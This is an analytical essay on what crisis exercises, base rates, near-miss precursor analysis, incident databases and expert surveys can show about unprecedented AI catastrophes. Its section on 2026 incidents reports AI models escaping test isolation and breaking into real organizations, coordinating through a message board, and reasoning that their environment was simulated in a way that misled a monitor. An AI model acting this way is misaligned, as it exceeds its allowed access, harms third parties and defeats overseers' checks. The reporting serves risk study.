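# Crisis Exercises and the Statistical Record as Evidence About Unprecedented AI Catastrophes

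## Two kinds of evidence about disasters

Crisis exercises are simulations in which people act out a disaster to learn how it might unfold. Governments, think tanks and artificial intelligence (AI) companies hold them to study catastrophes that advanced AI might cause, such as an attack on a power grid that an AI system plans and carries out, or an epidemic of a pathogen designed with AI's help. Insurers and regulators usually judge a danger by how often it has happened before, but no catastrophe of this sort has happened yet. Exercises supply another kind of evidence, and scholars disagree about what sort of knowledge it provides.

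A car insurer sets premiums using records of past claims. Suppose it covers 100,000 drivers, and 5,000 of them make a claim in a year, at an average cost of $4,000. The claim rate is 5%, so the expected cost per driver is 0.05 × $4,000 = $200, and the premium has to cover that plus expenses and profit. If drivers' accidents are largely independent, the standard error of the claim rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 100,000), or about 0.07 of a percentage point. The insurer doesn't need to know which drivers will crash, as long as next year's driving resembles last year's.

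In a crisis exercise, officials might spend a day responding to a simulated cyberattack. At nine o'clock the organizers announce that hospitals in three cities have lost the use of their computers, and that the attacker seems to be an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. Someone proposes cutting off the regional network, but nobody knows who has the legal authority to order that. By evening the organizers have several pages of notes on unclear powers, missing telephone numbers and a quarrel over what to tell the public. These notes may be very useful, but they contain no data on how often such attacks happen.

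The insurer's 5% is a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened, per year or per opportunity, in a defined set of past cases. The choice of set matters because a young driver belongs both to drivers under 25 and to drivers in general, and the two groups have different rates. The claims table is a statistical record, a set of counted past events that can be used to estimate frequencies and losses. Enactment is any method of learning about a disaster by acting it out or modeling it instead of counting past cases. An exercise is an enactment in which people play roles in a simulated crisis, around a table (a tabletop exercise), against an opponent (a wargame) or with real equipment and staff. An adjudicator, either a person or a computer system, decides what follows from the players' moves.

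### Collier's distinction

In *Enacting catastrophe* (2008), the social scientist Stephen Collier described enactment as a new form of knowledge about collective life. Collier traced it through American civil defense planning in the late 1940s, the modeling of natural hazards in the 1960s and 1970s, and the terrorism risk assessments of the 2000s, which some proposed using to distribute federal money. In each setting, experts had to estimate how likely a catastrophe was and how bad it would be. Collier contrasts enactment with an older form of knowledge, which the geographer Ben Anderson calls "statistical-archival" reasoning in *Preemption, precaution, preparedness* (2010).

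Archival-statistical knowledge begins with records of deaths, fires or crashes in a large population over many years. The analyst sorts these into classes and looks for regularities to produce a rate, often with an average loss attached. Enactment begins with a hypothetical event. A planner who assumes that a bomb of a given size falls on a given city needs an inventory of what is there and an estimate of how each thing would withstand the blast. The planner can then calculate the losses, or have people play through the consequences to produce a list of breakdowns and hard decisions. Enactment does not provide the probability that the bomb will fall, which must be supplied separately if it is needed.

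Collier's argument belongs to a debate over the "risk society", the sociologist Ulrich Beck's name for a world whose gravest dangers are by-products of its own technology. Beck held that statistical techniques can no longer predict such dangers. *Uncertain Governance and Resilient Subjects in the Risk Society* (O'Malley, 2013) summarizes his view as leaving only estimation and imagination. Collier argues that the newer approaches experts use beyond the statistical record are coherent forms of knowledge and practice with a traceable history, and are not merely idiosyncratic or subjective.

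A practice can have settled rules, trained practitioners and a long history and still yield false results, as astrology did. Collier gives good reason to study enactment as a form of knowledge, but the coherence of the practice alone does not show whether a particular enactment represents its disaster accurately.

The record is also not always as self-sufficient as the car insurer's table suggests. O'Malley calls the choice between statistical calculation and virtually no useful calculation a "crude binary", and notes that fire insurers ran profitable and fairly stable businesses well into the twentieth century without actuarial tables, which use past losses to work out premiums. Even where statistical models exist, actuaries often treat them only as a guide to a business decision. Enactments also rely on records, since a modeler who invents a pandemic takes the figures for contagion and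 lethality from real ones. The distinction is therefore whether a conclusion rests mainly on past counts or on a constructed event, and many real assessments use some of each.

### Prevention and preparedness

The sociologist Andrew Lakoff (2008) argues in *The generic biothreat, or, how we became unprepared* that over three decades American health and security officials came to treat infectious disease as a problem of preparedness as well as prevention, and perhaps more of preparedness. To prevent disease, health officials use the statistical record. They calculate rates of illness and death over large populations and long periods, find regularities in them, and act on the causes. To prepare, officials start from a disaster they assume they cannot rule out and try to find out what would break. Experts construct a single plausible event and play it through, a method that *Cultural Anthropology*'s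 overview of the article describes, in Lakoff's phrase, as "imaginative enactment".

An earlier article by Lakoff, *Preparing for the Next Emergency* (2007), ties the change to insurance, arguing that preparedness becomes prominent with threats that nobody can manage by calculating probabilities. Many preparedness techniques are older than that concern with disease. *Distributed preparedness* (Collier and Lakoff, 2008) traces them to the civil defense programs of the early Cold War.

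Planning with scenarios affects what officials look at. In an essay on Hurricane Katrina for the Social Science Research Council, Lakoff describes fifteen disaster scenarios, including a major hurricane, that the US Department of Homeland Security had chosen for their plausibility and catastrophic scale. Planners who use such scenarios ask about spare hospital capacity, evacuation plans and the electrical grid. They do not treat the poverty rate or the share of people without health insurance as a sign of readiness, although Lakoff thinks that living conditions helped turn Katrina from a disaster into a catastrophe. An AI exercise can also overlook conditions that existed before the emergency. If it starts with the attack already under way, the players will find faults in the response but will have little occasion to ask whether the developer should have tested the system for longer before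 releasing it.

The resulting claims also take a peculiar form. Lakoff, in *Unprepared* (2017), observes that the Americans who argued for biological defenses in the 1990s usually spoke in the conditional because they were describing an event without precedent. The epidemiologist Donald Henderson, who had directed the World Health Organization's eradication of smallpox, thought a smallpox attack unlikely, "but were it to occur it would be a real catastrophe". A conditional claim is about what would happen if the initiating event occurred. The initiating event is the occurrence that starts a crisis, and an exercise takes it as given. Henderson's remark combines a conditional claim with a claim about probability, and each needs its own support. Playing out the epidemic might show that vaccine would run short, but it could not show how likely an attack was.

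Lakoff's 2008 article discusses Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, and concludes that the scenario-based exercise served to "authorize knowledge claims in the absence of actual events". Lakoff uses "authorize" in a sociological sense, meaning that the exercise gave certain claims standing among officials, whether or not the claims deserved it.

### Exercises and their neighbors

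People use "exercise", "scenario" and "simulation" loosely, and this causes trouble, because the things they name differ a good deal as evidence.

A written scenario describes a possible future for others to read. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, calls scenario planning "a non-calculative technique for imagining alternative futures" and traces it from American thermonuclear defense projects to company boardrooms. Most exercises contain a scenario but add players, who may do things its writer did not foresee. Israel's national exercise, Turning Point, held every year since 2007, includes both the writing and the playing. The anthropologist Limor Samimian-Darash (2016), in *Practicing Uncertainty*, observed the organizers preparing the 2015 edition. They choose a theme, write a national story, and spend months turning it into hundreds of pages of incidents. The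 incidents remain a text until the exercise week, when a computer system sends them to ministries and municipalities. Staff in the Transport Ministry's situation room learn within minutes that rockets have hit Haifa port and that another has struck an ammonia tank. Samimian-Darash found that the single planned story broke up into many smaller events as participants responded, sometimes with consequences nobody expected.

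A forecast differs from both in that it can turn out wrong. When a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening this year, others can score the forecast, at least as one of many. The designer of an exercise makes no such prediction. One of the officials behind Turning Point told Samimian-Darash of the chosen scenario, "This is not a prophecy, it's a decision." So whether the disaster later happens is no measure of the exercise's merit as a prediction.

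In a drill, people practice a known procedure, such as leaving a building when the alarm sounds, and the organizers check whether they follow it. In an exercise, the right steps are at least partly an open question, though organizers can blur the distinction. *The myth of preparedness*, a hostile essay in *Radical Philosophy*, describes British counterterrorism exercises called Project Argus, in which participants watch a film of a bomb attack and then respond by the clock. The first five minutes are for communicating with people nearby, fifteen minutes for taking control, forty for reassurance, and two hours for working with the emergency services. The essay argues that the participants rehearse a "foregone conclusion". Samimian-Darash reports nearly the opposite approach in Turning Point, whose organizers seek neither specific responses nor the best solution and use the event to bring new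 problems to light. Both accounts may well be right about their own case. As described, Argus is mostly a drill. It may train people usefully, but it can reveal little about how an attack would go, because its organizers decided that in advance.

A catastrophe model is a computer model that estimates losses by simulating many disasters over an inventory of people and property. Anderson describes one for infectious disease that generates about 2,000 possible pandemics. An exercise usually follows one course of events, or a handful, with real people making the decisions, while a model can cover thousands but has to replace the people with assumptions. In Anderson's classification, the evidence from an exercise is the participants' own experience, from which they take away an insight or a "lesson learnt". Neither method involves observing the AI itself. For that, researchers use a staged test,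 in which they place an AI system in an invented situation and record its actions over many runs.

### Risk, uncertainty and events nobody has listed

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the best-known distinction between measurable and unmeasurable dangers. Under what Knight called risk, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, either by reasoning, as with a fair die, or by counting similar cases. Knight's example is a champagne maker who knows almost exactly what share of the bottles will burst and treats the breakage as an ordinary cost. Under uncertainty, people can say what might happen but have no sound way to measure how probable it is, typically because the situation is too unlike others to be grouped with them. A car insurer deals mostly with risk, while an official who wonders whether an AI-driven attack will close the country's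 hospitals this year faces uncertainty, because no table gives the odds of such an attack.

Philosophers and statisticians in the tradition of Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage reply that there are always odds. A person who would accept a bet at one price and refuse it at another reveals a probability, whether or not any record supports it. One can accept this and still keep most of Knight's distinction. The insurer's 5% and an official's hunch of 5% are both probabilities, but the experience of 100,000 drivers keeps the insurer's figure stable, while a single piece of news might reasonably move the official's to 1% or 20%.

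Knight's uncertainty still requires a list of possible events, and sometimes nobody can provide one. An engineer in 1850, who had no concept of a nuclear reactor, could not have given even a bad estimate of the probability of a meltdown. Michel Callon, Pierre Lascoumes and Yannick Barthe, whom O'Malley quotes, make the general point that the probabilistic approach "requires prior knowledge of the emergent event". Exercises only partly solve this problem, because their designers cannot include a danger they have not thought of, though players sometimes stumble on one.

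It is also easy to mistake a failure to rank threats for a failure to imagine them. The US commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 named a failure of imagination as the most important failure. Yet, as O'Malley points out, the commission also noted that the North American Aerospace Defense Command had imagined aircraft as weapons. O'Malley suspects that the commissioners overlooked how many other imagined attacks analysts would have had to weigh. If that is right, officials lacked a way to rank the threats they had already imagined, and imagining more would have given them more to rank.

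### Three senses of "unprecedented"

People call an event unprecedented when nothing of its kind has ever happened, when smaller events of its kind have happened but none as large, or when the same harm has happened many times but from other causes. How much of the statistical record is still useful as evidence depends on which of these they mean.

Doctors knew smallpox well, but they had no experience of the large-scale, deliberate attack that worried Henderson. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, said that with disease as a weapon "we are in a world we haven't ever really been in before". Records of natural outbreaks could help an analyst estimate how smallpox would spread after an attack, but not how often attacks would happen.

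AI catastrophes come in all three varieties. An epidemic from a pathogen designed with AI would, like the smallpox attack, do a familiar kind of harm by a new route. But a designed pathogen might also behave unlike any natural one, which would make past outbreaks a poorer guide to its course. Cyberattacks are common and attackers already use AI in them, so an AI-driven attack that shut down hospitals and power across a country would be new mainly in scale. An AI system that escaped human control and took power from governments would be new in kind. Milder incidents may resemble parts of that path, but no completed case is on record. People who call AI catastrophe unprecedented may therefore not disagree with those who point to the world's long experience of epidemics and blackouts.

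Officials who lack a statistical record will still hold exercises and draw lessons from them. This raises the questions of what an exercise shows about the crisis it imitates, and whether it justifies a government or a company in spending its own money on precautions or forcing others to take them. An exercise may show little about the crisis and still justify a cheap precaution, since even weak evidence of a very large loss may be enough.

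## What the record says about an event that has never happened

AI chatbots came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the four years since, no AI system has caused a catastrophe, defined as an event that kills more than 10 million people. Statisticians can estimate a probability from a record with no events, but with so few years of data, the estimate depends mostly on their assumptions.

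### Four clean years

If the probability of a catastrophe is the same every year, p, and the years are independent, the chance of four years without one is (1 − p)^4. That chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%, which is the exact 95% upper bound on p. Four years without a catastrophe therefore exclude only yearly probabilities above about 53%, at the 95% confidence level.

| Yearly probability of a catastrophe | Chance of four clean years |
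|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 96% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 53% | 5% |

Someone who puts the danger at 1% a year and someone who puts it at 0.01% both expected a record with no catastrophe, so neither has much reason to change their estimate. The probability of that record under the first estimate divided by its probability under the second (the likelihood ratio) is 0.96, which is so close to 1 that the record is almost no evidence for either estimate over the other.

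Estimating p as a single figure instead of a bound requires a prior, which is an assumption about p made before seeing the data. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary year with a catastrophe and one without, so the estimate is (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 17%. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior with more weight near 0 and 1, which adds half an imaginary year of each kind and gives (0 + 0.5)/(4 + 1), or 10%.

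Both priors put the average chance of a catastrophe at 50% before the first year began, which hardly anyone believed in 2022. Someone might instead start at 1%, held as firmly as if they had already observed a hundred years, one of them catastrophic. Four years without a catastrophe would lower that estimate to 1/104, or 0.96%. The result also depends on the unit of time, since Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of a catastrophe in the next twelve months when applied to 48 clean months, but 17% when applied to four clean years.

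A longer record would help, but slowly. Getting the 95% bound below 1% a year would take about 298 years without an event (from 0.99^n = 0.05), so a count that began in 2022 would end around 2320. Even a 1% annual risk is not reassuring for an event of this size, since it means an average of at least 100,000 deaths a year.

All of this assumes a constant hazard, meaning that p is the same every year, but AI changes too fast for that to be true. Suppose the true probability was 0.1% in the first year and doubled each year after. The chance of four years without a catastrophe would be 98.5%, so the record would very likely look as it does now. But the chance of a catastrophe over the next four years would be about 22%. The hazard could also fall, if safeguards improved faster than the systems' abilities. The clean record is consistent with that too, but estimates based on the early years would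 then overstate the later danger.

Counting uses instead of years doesn't fix the calculation. The chance of catastrophe per conversation looks tiny because people have held many billions of conversations with chatbots. But if next year brings as many conversations as the past four years together, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe next year rises from 53% to 95%.

### Borrowing a longer record

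When the record of an event is short, analysts usually look for a longer record of similar events, which they call a reference class. To estimate the risk from a designed pathogen, an analyst might count pandemics. Roughly three since 1900 have killed more than 10 million people (the 1918 influenza, AIDS and COVID-19), or one about every 42 years. An analyst who counted new technologies would find very few that killed millions. People who expect AI to surpass human abilities sometimes compare it to the arrival of a more capable species, which often went badly for the species already there. Sceptics prefer to look at past predictions that technology would end the world, all of which have failed so far.

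An AI catastrophe would belong to every one of these classes, and they give very different rates. The logician John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that a thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works fairly well for a young driver, because an insurer has thousands of claims from drivers under 25. The narrow classes for AI are empty, and the wide ones consist mostly of things unlike AI. An analyst can average the rates from several classes, but has to choose the weights without any record to base them on.

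Another approach extrapolates from small AI incidents to large ones. It relies on heavy-tailed distributions, in which enormous events are rare but far more common than a bell curve would suggest. In the simplest of these, the power law, the share of events larger than x is (x/m)^(−α), where m is the size of the smallest event counted and α measures how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Suppose that over ten years 1,000 AI incidents each cost at least $1 million. If α is 1, one incident in 1,000 exceeds $1 billion, or one every ten years on average. If α is 1.5, the share drops to about one in 32,000, or one every 316 years. An estimate of α from the 25 largest incidents would have a standard error of about a fifth of its value, which is too large to distinguish the two cases with confidence.

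The method works best where one process produces events of every size, as with earthquakes. It may suit cyberattacks, since an attack that shuts down a hundred hospitals could be a larger version of one that shuts down three. It works much less well for an AI system taking power from governments, because an error such as a chatbot inventing a legal citation isn't a smaller version of a takeover. Recording a million more such errors wouldn't help estimate how often takeovers happen.

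Some disasters can also leave nobody to record them. *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, explains why the surviving record therefore understates how often such disasters happen. Suppose half of 100 possible histories contain a disaster that humanity survives only one time in ten. People remain in the 50 histories without the disaster and in five of the others. These survivors find a disaster in 5 of 55 pasts, or 9%, although the true frequency was 50%.

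How far to correct for survivorship is contested. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen and lives. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he can still reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival is some evidence that the hazard is low. Either way, the correction matters only for disasters that kill nearly everyone. An event that killed 10 million people would leave more than 99.8% of humanity alive to record it, so survivorship does not explain the four years without an event that large.

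A record full of disasters can also mislead planners if they treat the worst past event as the worst possible one. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, in *Antifragile* (2012), called this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet who mocked the fool for believing that the tallest mountain he had seen was the tallest in existence. The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant prepared for a tsunami of about 3.1 meters, the height that the 1960 Chilean tsunami had reached at a nearby port. The operator later raised the figure to 5.7 meters, but the tsunami of March 2011 rose to about 14 meters at the site.

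Every worst case on record was unprecedented when it happened. If years are alike and independent, the chance that the next one sets a new record after n years is 1/(n + 1), which is one in five after four years. The chance is presumably higher when a technology is spreading and gaining abilities. The formula doesn't give the size of the next record, and a planner can't prepare for every possible size. Sometimes older evidence helps. Before the 2011 tsunami in Japan, geologists had found sand that a tsunami in 869 carried far inland on the same coast. AI has no comparable older record, so analysts look for events that went part of the way toward a catastrophe.

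### Near misses at nuclear plants

A precursor is a real incident in which some, but not all, of the steps leading to a catastrophe occurred. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied precursors since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor program. Core damage, in which the fuel overheats and begins to fail, is too rare at American reactors to estimate its frequency by counting cases, but partial failures are common enough to count, and operators must report them.

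An analyst begins with a model of the plant that lists the events that could start an accident and the safety systems that would then have to fail. The analyst marks whatever failed in the real incident as failed and leaves everything else at its usual failure probability, taken from tests and operating experience. The model then gives the probability that the incident would have gone on to damage the core.

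Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid and one of its two emergency generators does not start. If the other generator has a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and the staff then have a 1 in 10 chance of not restoring power in time, the probability of core damage is 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 500. The commission counts an incident as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. Its analysts estimated the probability of core damage from the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama at about 1 in 5.

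Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the years of reactor operation gives a rough frequency of core damage. A 1982 study for the commission did this for the 1970s and estimated 2 to 5 cases per 1,000 reactor-years, far above the one per 20,000 reactor-years that the commission's *Reactor Safety Study* had calculated in 1975. The estimate was imprecise because a few events, chiefly the accident at Three Mile Island, accounted for most of the total. It still gave regulators a reason to doubt the earlier calculation without waiting for more meltdowns.

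### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 two leading AI developers disclosed incidents that look like precursors. OpenAI (2026) reported that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking a test of hacking ability, for which some of their usual refusals had been reduced, and were trying to get the test answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it.

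The news led Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, across six of 141,006 test runs, in which its Claude models gained access to the systems of real organizations. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

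Before July, an outsider counting such break-ins at Anthropic would have reported zero, even though at least one had already happened, because nobody had looked in the right place. The count of four years without a catastrophe, given at the start of this section, is less prone to that error because 10 million deaths are hard to overlook. But a record of near misses depends heavily on who is searching for them.

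The disclosures also show how much an estimated rate depends on the choice of reference class. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, while the six runs found by the first search are one in 23,500 of the runs it covered. When Anthropic recreated the situation from the most worrying case as a staged test, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The low rates mostly reflect how rarely a model encountered that situation, while the high rates reflect how models behaved once they were in it. A forecast needs both, along with some idea of how often the situation will arise outside a laboratory. Anthropic is cautious about the staged results because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

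An analyst following the nuclear method would next list the barriers that held. In Anthropic's cases, each model worked alone, stuck to its assigned exercise and did not try to hide its actions. The first barrier was missing at OpenAI, where Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that hundreds of agents coordinated the Hugging Face attack through a message board. For humans to lose control, the systems would also have to pursue aims beyond the task, keep running after people tried to stop them, and do harm on a vast scale.

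The analogy starts to fail here because nobody has failure rates for those steps. If each of the three had a one in ten chance of following from the last, the incident would score one in 1,000 and count as significant by the nuclear commission's standard. At one in 100 each, it would score one in a million and barely count as a precursor. Multiplying also assumes that barriers fail independently, and Anthropic found a case where they would not have. Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning that the internet around it was simulated also led an automated monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. But another monitor, built to block dangerous actions as they happen, caught the behavior reliably in tests.

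### What the break-ins are precursors of

Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics, argues in Mapping Ignorance's *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026) that AI agents don't "go rogue". He writes that if companies leave the limits of a task unspecified, they should expect software to try every available means. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, compares the tests to a demonstration in which a guided missile veered off course, and objects to inferring bad intentions from unexpected behavior.

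Precursor analysis doesn't depend on intent, since it also applies to mechanical failures such as a stuck valve. Whether clearer limits would have prevented the attacks matters more, and the evidence on this is mixed. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the older model involved, Claude Opus 4.7, went ahead much less often, which supports Desai. Clearer signs that the targets were real changed Claude Mythos 5's behavior little until the evidence became unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had judged that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, the fit between a model's behavior and what its developers intend. By September, it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and were biased toward interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

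Better isolation is not a complete solution either. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, but OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment through a flaw that nobody knew about.

Sources told Mills that some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face incident as a one-off and expect later incidents to be milder. That could be the Lucretius problem again, although they say that controls have improved and that the test was unusual and used an unreleased model. Other executives and researchers had limited confidence that companies could prevent all such behavior. A security executive quoted in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* also expects more incidents.

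Biddle's own candidate for a near miss comes from outside the laboratories. Citing CNN, he describes a US military analyst who used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and American forces prepared to intercept it. If the story is accurate, the danger arose because an official trusted a false document, not because a model escaped containment, and a search of test transcripts would never find it.

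### What incident databases count

Nuclear operators must report failures to a single regulator, while most public data on AI failures comes from volunteers and the press. The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, collects reports of harm or near harm involving AI systems and groups reports of the same event into one entry. It now holds well over 1,000 incidents, including car crashes, wrongful arrests and deepfake fraud. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 used this database to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a separate monitor that automatically sorts news articles and distinguishes incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could have. The hazards are the closest thing to a list of precursors in public data.

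A rise of 56% could mean that AI became more dangerous, that more people used it, or that journalists paid more attention. We can't tell which from the databases because they have no denominator, such as the hours that people or agents spent using the systems. They also omit incidents that companies don't disclose. Mills reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that evaluators would consider problematic. Most had caused no known harm, and many had not become public. Some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave, so researchers would have to sort even a complete list before calculating a rate.

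### Experts in place of a record

When there are no past events to count, researchers can survey people with relevant knowledge. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 people, 87% of them current or former US government staff, on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 15% to 75%. Most respondents put the probability of a catastrophe with more than 10 million deaths before 2050 below 10%, but 26% put it at 10% or higher.

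The four years without a catastrophe don't show which of these people is right, because even a 10% chance by 2050, spread evenly, is only about 0.4% a year.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their sample. They recruited through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, so people who already worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. The survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development. The question about control was open to interpretation too. One respondent might count a break-in like the one at Hugging Face as AI outside human control, while another would count only a permanent loss of authority, so part of the spread in answers may come from different readings of the question. A median of 33% also doesn't justify the remark at the launch, recorded in Mauro's *What 111 National Security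 Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that respondents were "very confident" AI would escape control.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that a forecast can rest on past cases, a tested theory or the forecaster's judgment. They argue that human extinction by AI has no suitable set of past cases, and no theory like the orbital mechanics astronomers use to calculate the odds of an asteroid strike. Only judgment remains, and they see no reason for a government to treat it as a measurement. The large disagreements between forecasters support their argument. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters,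 people with excellent records on ordinary questions.

Those excellent records don't transfer easily to rare events. Forecasters score better the closer their forecasts are to what happens, and the error is often squared. If a disaster does not occur, a forecast of 1% has a squared error of 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.01% has practically none. Raising a forecast from 50% to 60% on an ordinary event that doesn't happen adds about a thousand times as much squared error as raising one from 0.01% to 1% on the disaster. A forecaster could therefore overstate every remote danger a hundredfold and still rank near the top.

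Some scholars would drop the numbers and much of the debate around them. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. They consider such futures impossible to prove or disprove, and want regulators to study how AI is built into society now. Their objection is fair for the complete path to extinction, but less so for its individual steps. For example, experiments could test whether a model can get out of a sealed test environment, and in 2026 OpenAI learned by accident that one could.

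Defenders of subjective probability reply that leaving out the number doesn't remove the guess. A government that spends nothing on a danger has in effect judged it too improbable to matter, and stating a probability of 2% at least lets critics see that judgment and challenge it. Scott Alexander also argues in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) that a figure conveys more than a phrase like "fairly unlikely", even when it isn't based on a frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have governments choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Someone still has to decide how wide that range is, which partly concedes the defenders' point. But Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint still holds, because an official who reads "33%" in a survey may easily assume it has the same kind of basis as an insurer's 5%.

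Such estimates should at least change when the evidence does. The survey closed on July 15, 2026, six days before OpenAI's disclosure, and its lead author says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that she is sure the later incidents would have influenced the results. Asking the same people the same questions again would show by how much, but not whether either set of answers was right.

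## What an exercise can and cannot establish

People draw conclusions of very different strength from the same exercise, ranging from claims about only the plan the players used to claims about how often real disasters happen. The table ranks five kinds of claim from easiest to hardest to support, using a simulated cyberattack on hospitals as the example.

| Claim | Example |
|---|---|
| This sequence is possible | An attack could close hospitals in three cities before anyone agreed to cut off the network |
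| This plan has this gap | The plan gives nobody the authority to cut off the network |
| People in these roles tend to respond like this | Ministers tend to wait until they know who the attacker is |
| Responses are distributed like this | About 60% of governments like this one would fail to coordinate within 48 hours |
| The catastrophe is this likely | The chance of such an attack next year is 1% |

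### Possible sequences

"This could happen" may mean that someone has shown an event to be possible, or only that nobody has shown it to be impossible. Gregor Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, describes several errors that come from confusing the two. Betz, a philosopher who has written mainly about climate and energy forecasts, counts a statement as seriously possible at a given time if and only if it is consistent with everything people know at that time. The climate scientist Judith Curry (2019) summarizes the two categories he builds on this definition. A possibility is verified if someone has shown it to be consistent with existing knowledge, and unverified if someone has proposed it but nobody has established it or ruled it out.

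It is hard to verify that a sequence of events is possible, because the steps must be possible together as well as individually. A scenario fails, for example, if it needs an attacker to stay hidden for a month while sending so much traffic that every network operator would notice. Betz applies the same standard to computer models, whose results count as verified possibilities only if the model, its parameter values and its starting conditions are jointly consistent with current science. He doubts that climate, energy or economic models meet this standard, because they include assumptions that scientists know to be false.

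Exercises also make such assumptions. Designers compress two days into one and give the attacker whatever abilities the story needs. If they choose a transmission rate that past outbreaks don't support, as critics said happened in Dark Winter, the resulting epidemic may not be possible in reality.

The US Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000 failed in a similar way. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Robert Rubel (2006) recalls that a small group of experts, playing the national leadership, made quick, aggressive decisions under pressure from the game's directors. Those decisions let the commanders below them strike first and win a crushing victory. The official report praised fast, networked command. Rubel, who had watched the game and later chaired the college's wargaming department, thought the leadership was played so unrealistically that the report's conclusion was invalid.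 Because the leadership was not believable, the game did not even show that such a victory was possible.

An exercise gives better evidence about the parts that people act out themselves. As Rubel points out, when players in separate rooms send one another orders over a network, real command and control takes place. If officials spend six hours unable to agree on who may cut off a network, the exercise shows that such a deadlock is possible, at least under the conditions of the exercise. The attack itself is still an assumption, and the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere. For example, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in 2026, which verified one step that an exercise could only have assumed.

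The worst outcome in a series of exercises is not necessarily the worst that could happen. Betz calls it a fallacy to treat whatever lies outside the verified range as impossible. For example, in 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a range for future sea level rise that came entirely from climate models. Everyone involved knew that the models left out the melting of polar ice sheets, so a rise outside that range was still possible.

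Betz goes further and faults the physicists who argued that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could not create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, because they had refuted only the proposed mechanisms and there might have been one that nobody had thought of. He still presumes that the collider is safe. His standard is logically correct but hard to act on, because an unknown mechanism might cause almost any disaster. A scenario is also more likely to be consistent with existing knowledge when people know little about the subject. The fact that nobody has ruled out a danger is therefore a reason to investigate it, but is little help in deciding how much to spend on it.

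### Gaps in a plan

An exercise can show that a plan has a gap if the players use the real plan, the people who would carry it out take part, and the trouble comes from the plan rather than the game. These conditions are fairly easy to meet because the plan already exists, unlike the disaster. Anyone who doubts the finding can check it afterwards, for example by reading the relevant statute or calling a phone number listed in the plan. A gap can be easier to establish than a possibility in Betz's strict sense, because a plan that fails to name an authority has that gap whether or not the imagined attack could happen.

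Rubel describes most knowledge from games as "indicative", meaning that it points to possibilities and likely causes, which people must then judge for themselves. He makes an exception for findings like the following. In one homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally after a disaster. In a military game, players found that none of the armed services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defenses to support an early airborne assault. RAND, the American research organization that pioneered crisis gaming, says in its brochure *A focus on gaming for research* that the idea of a hotline between Washington and Moscow also came out of a game, held in 1961.

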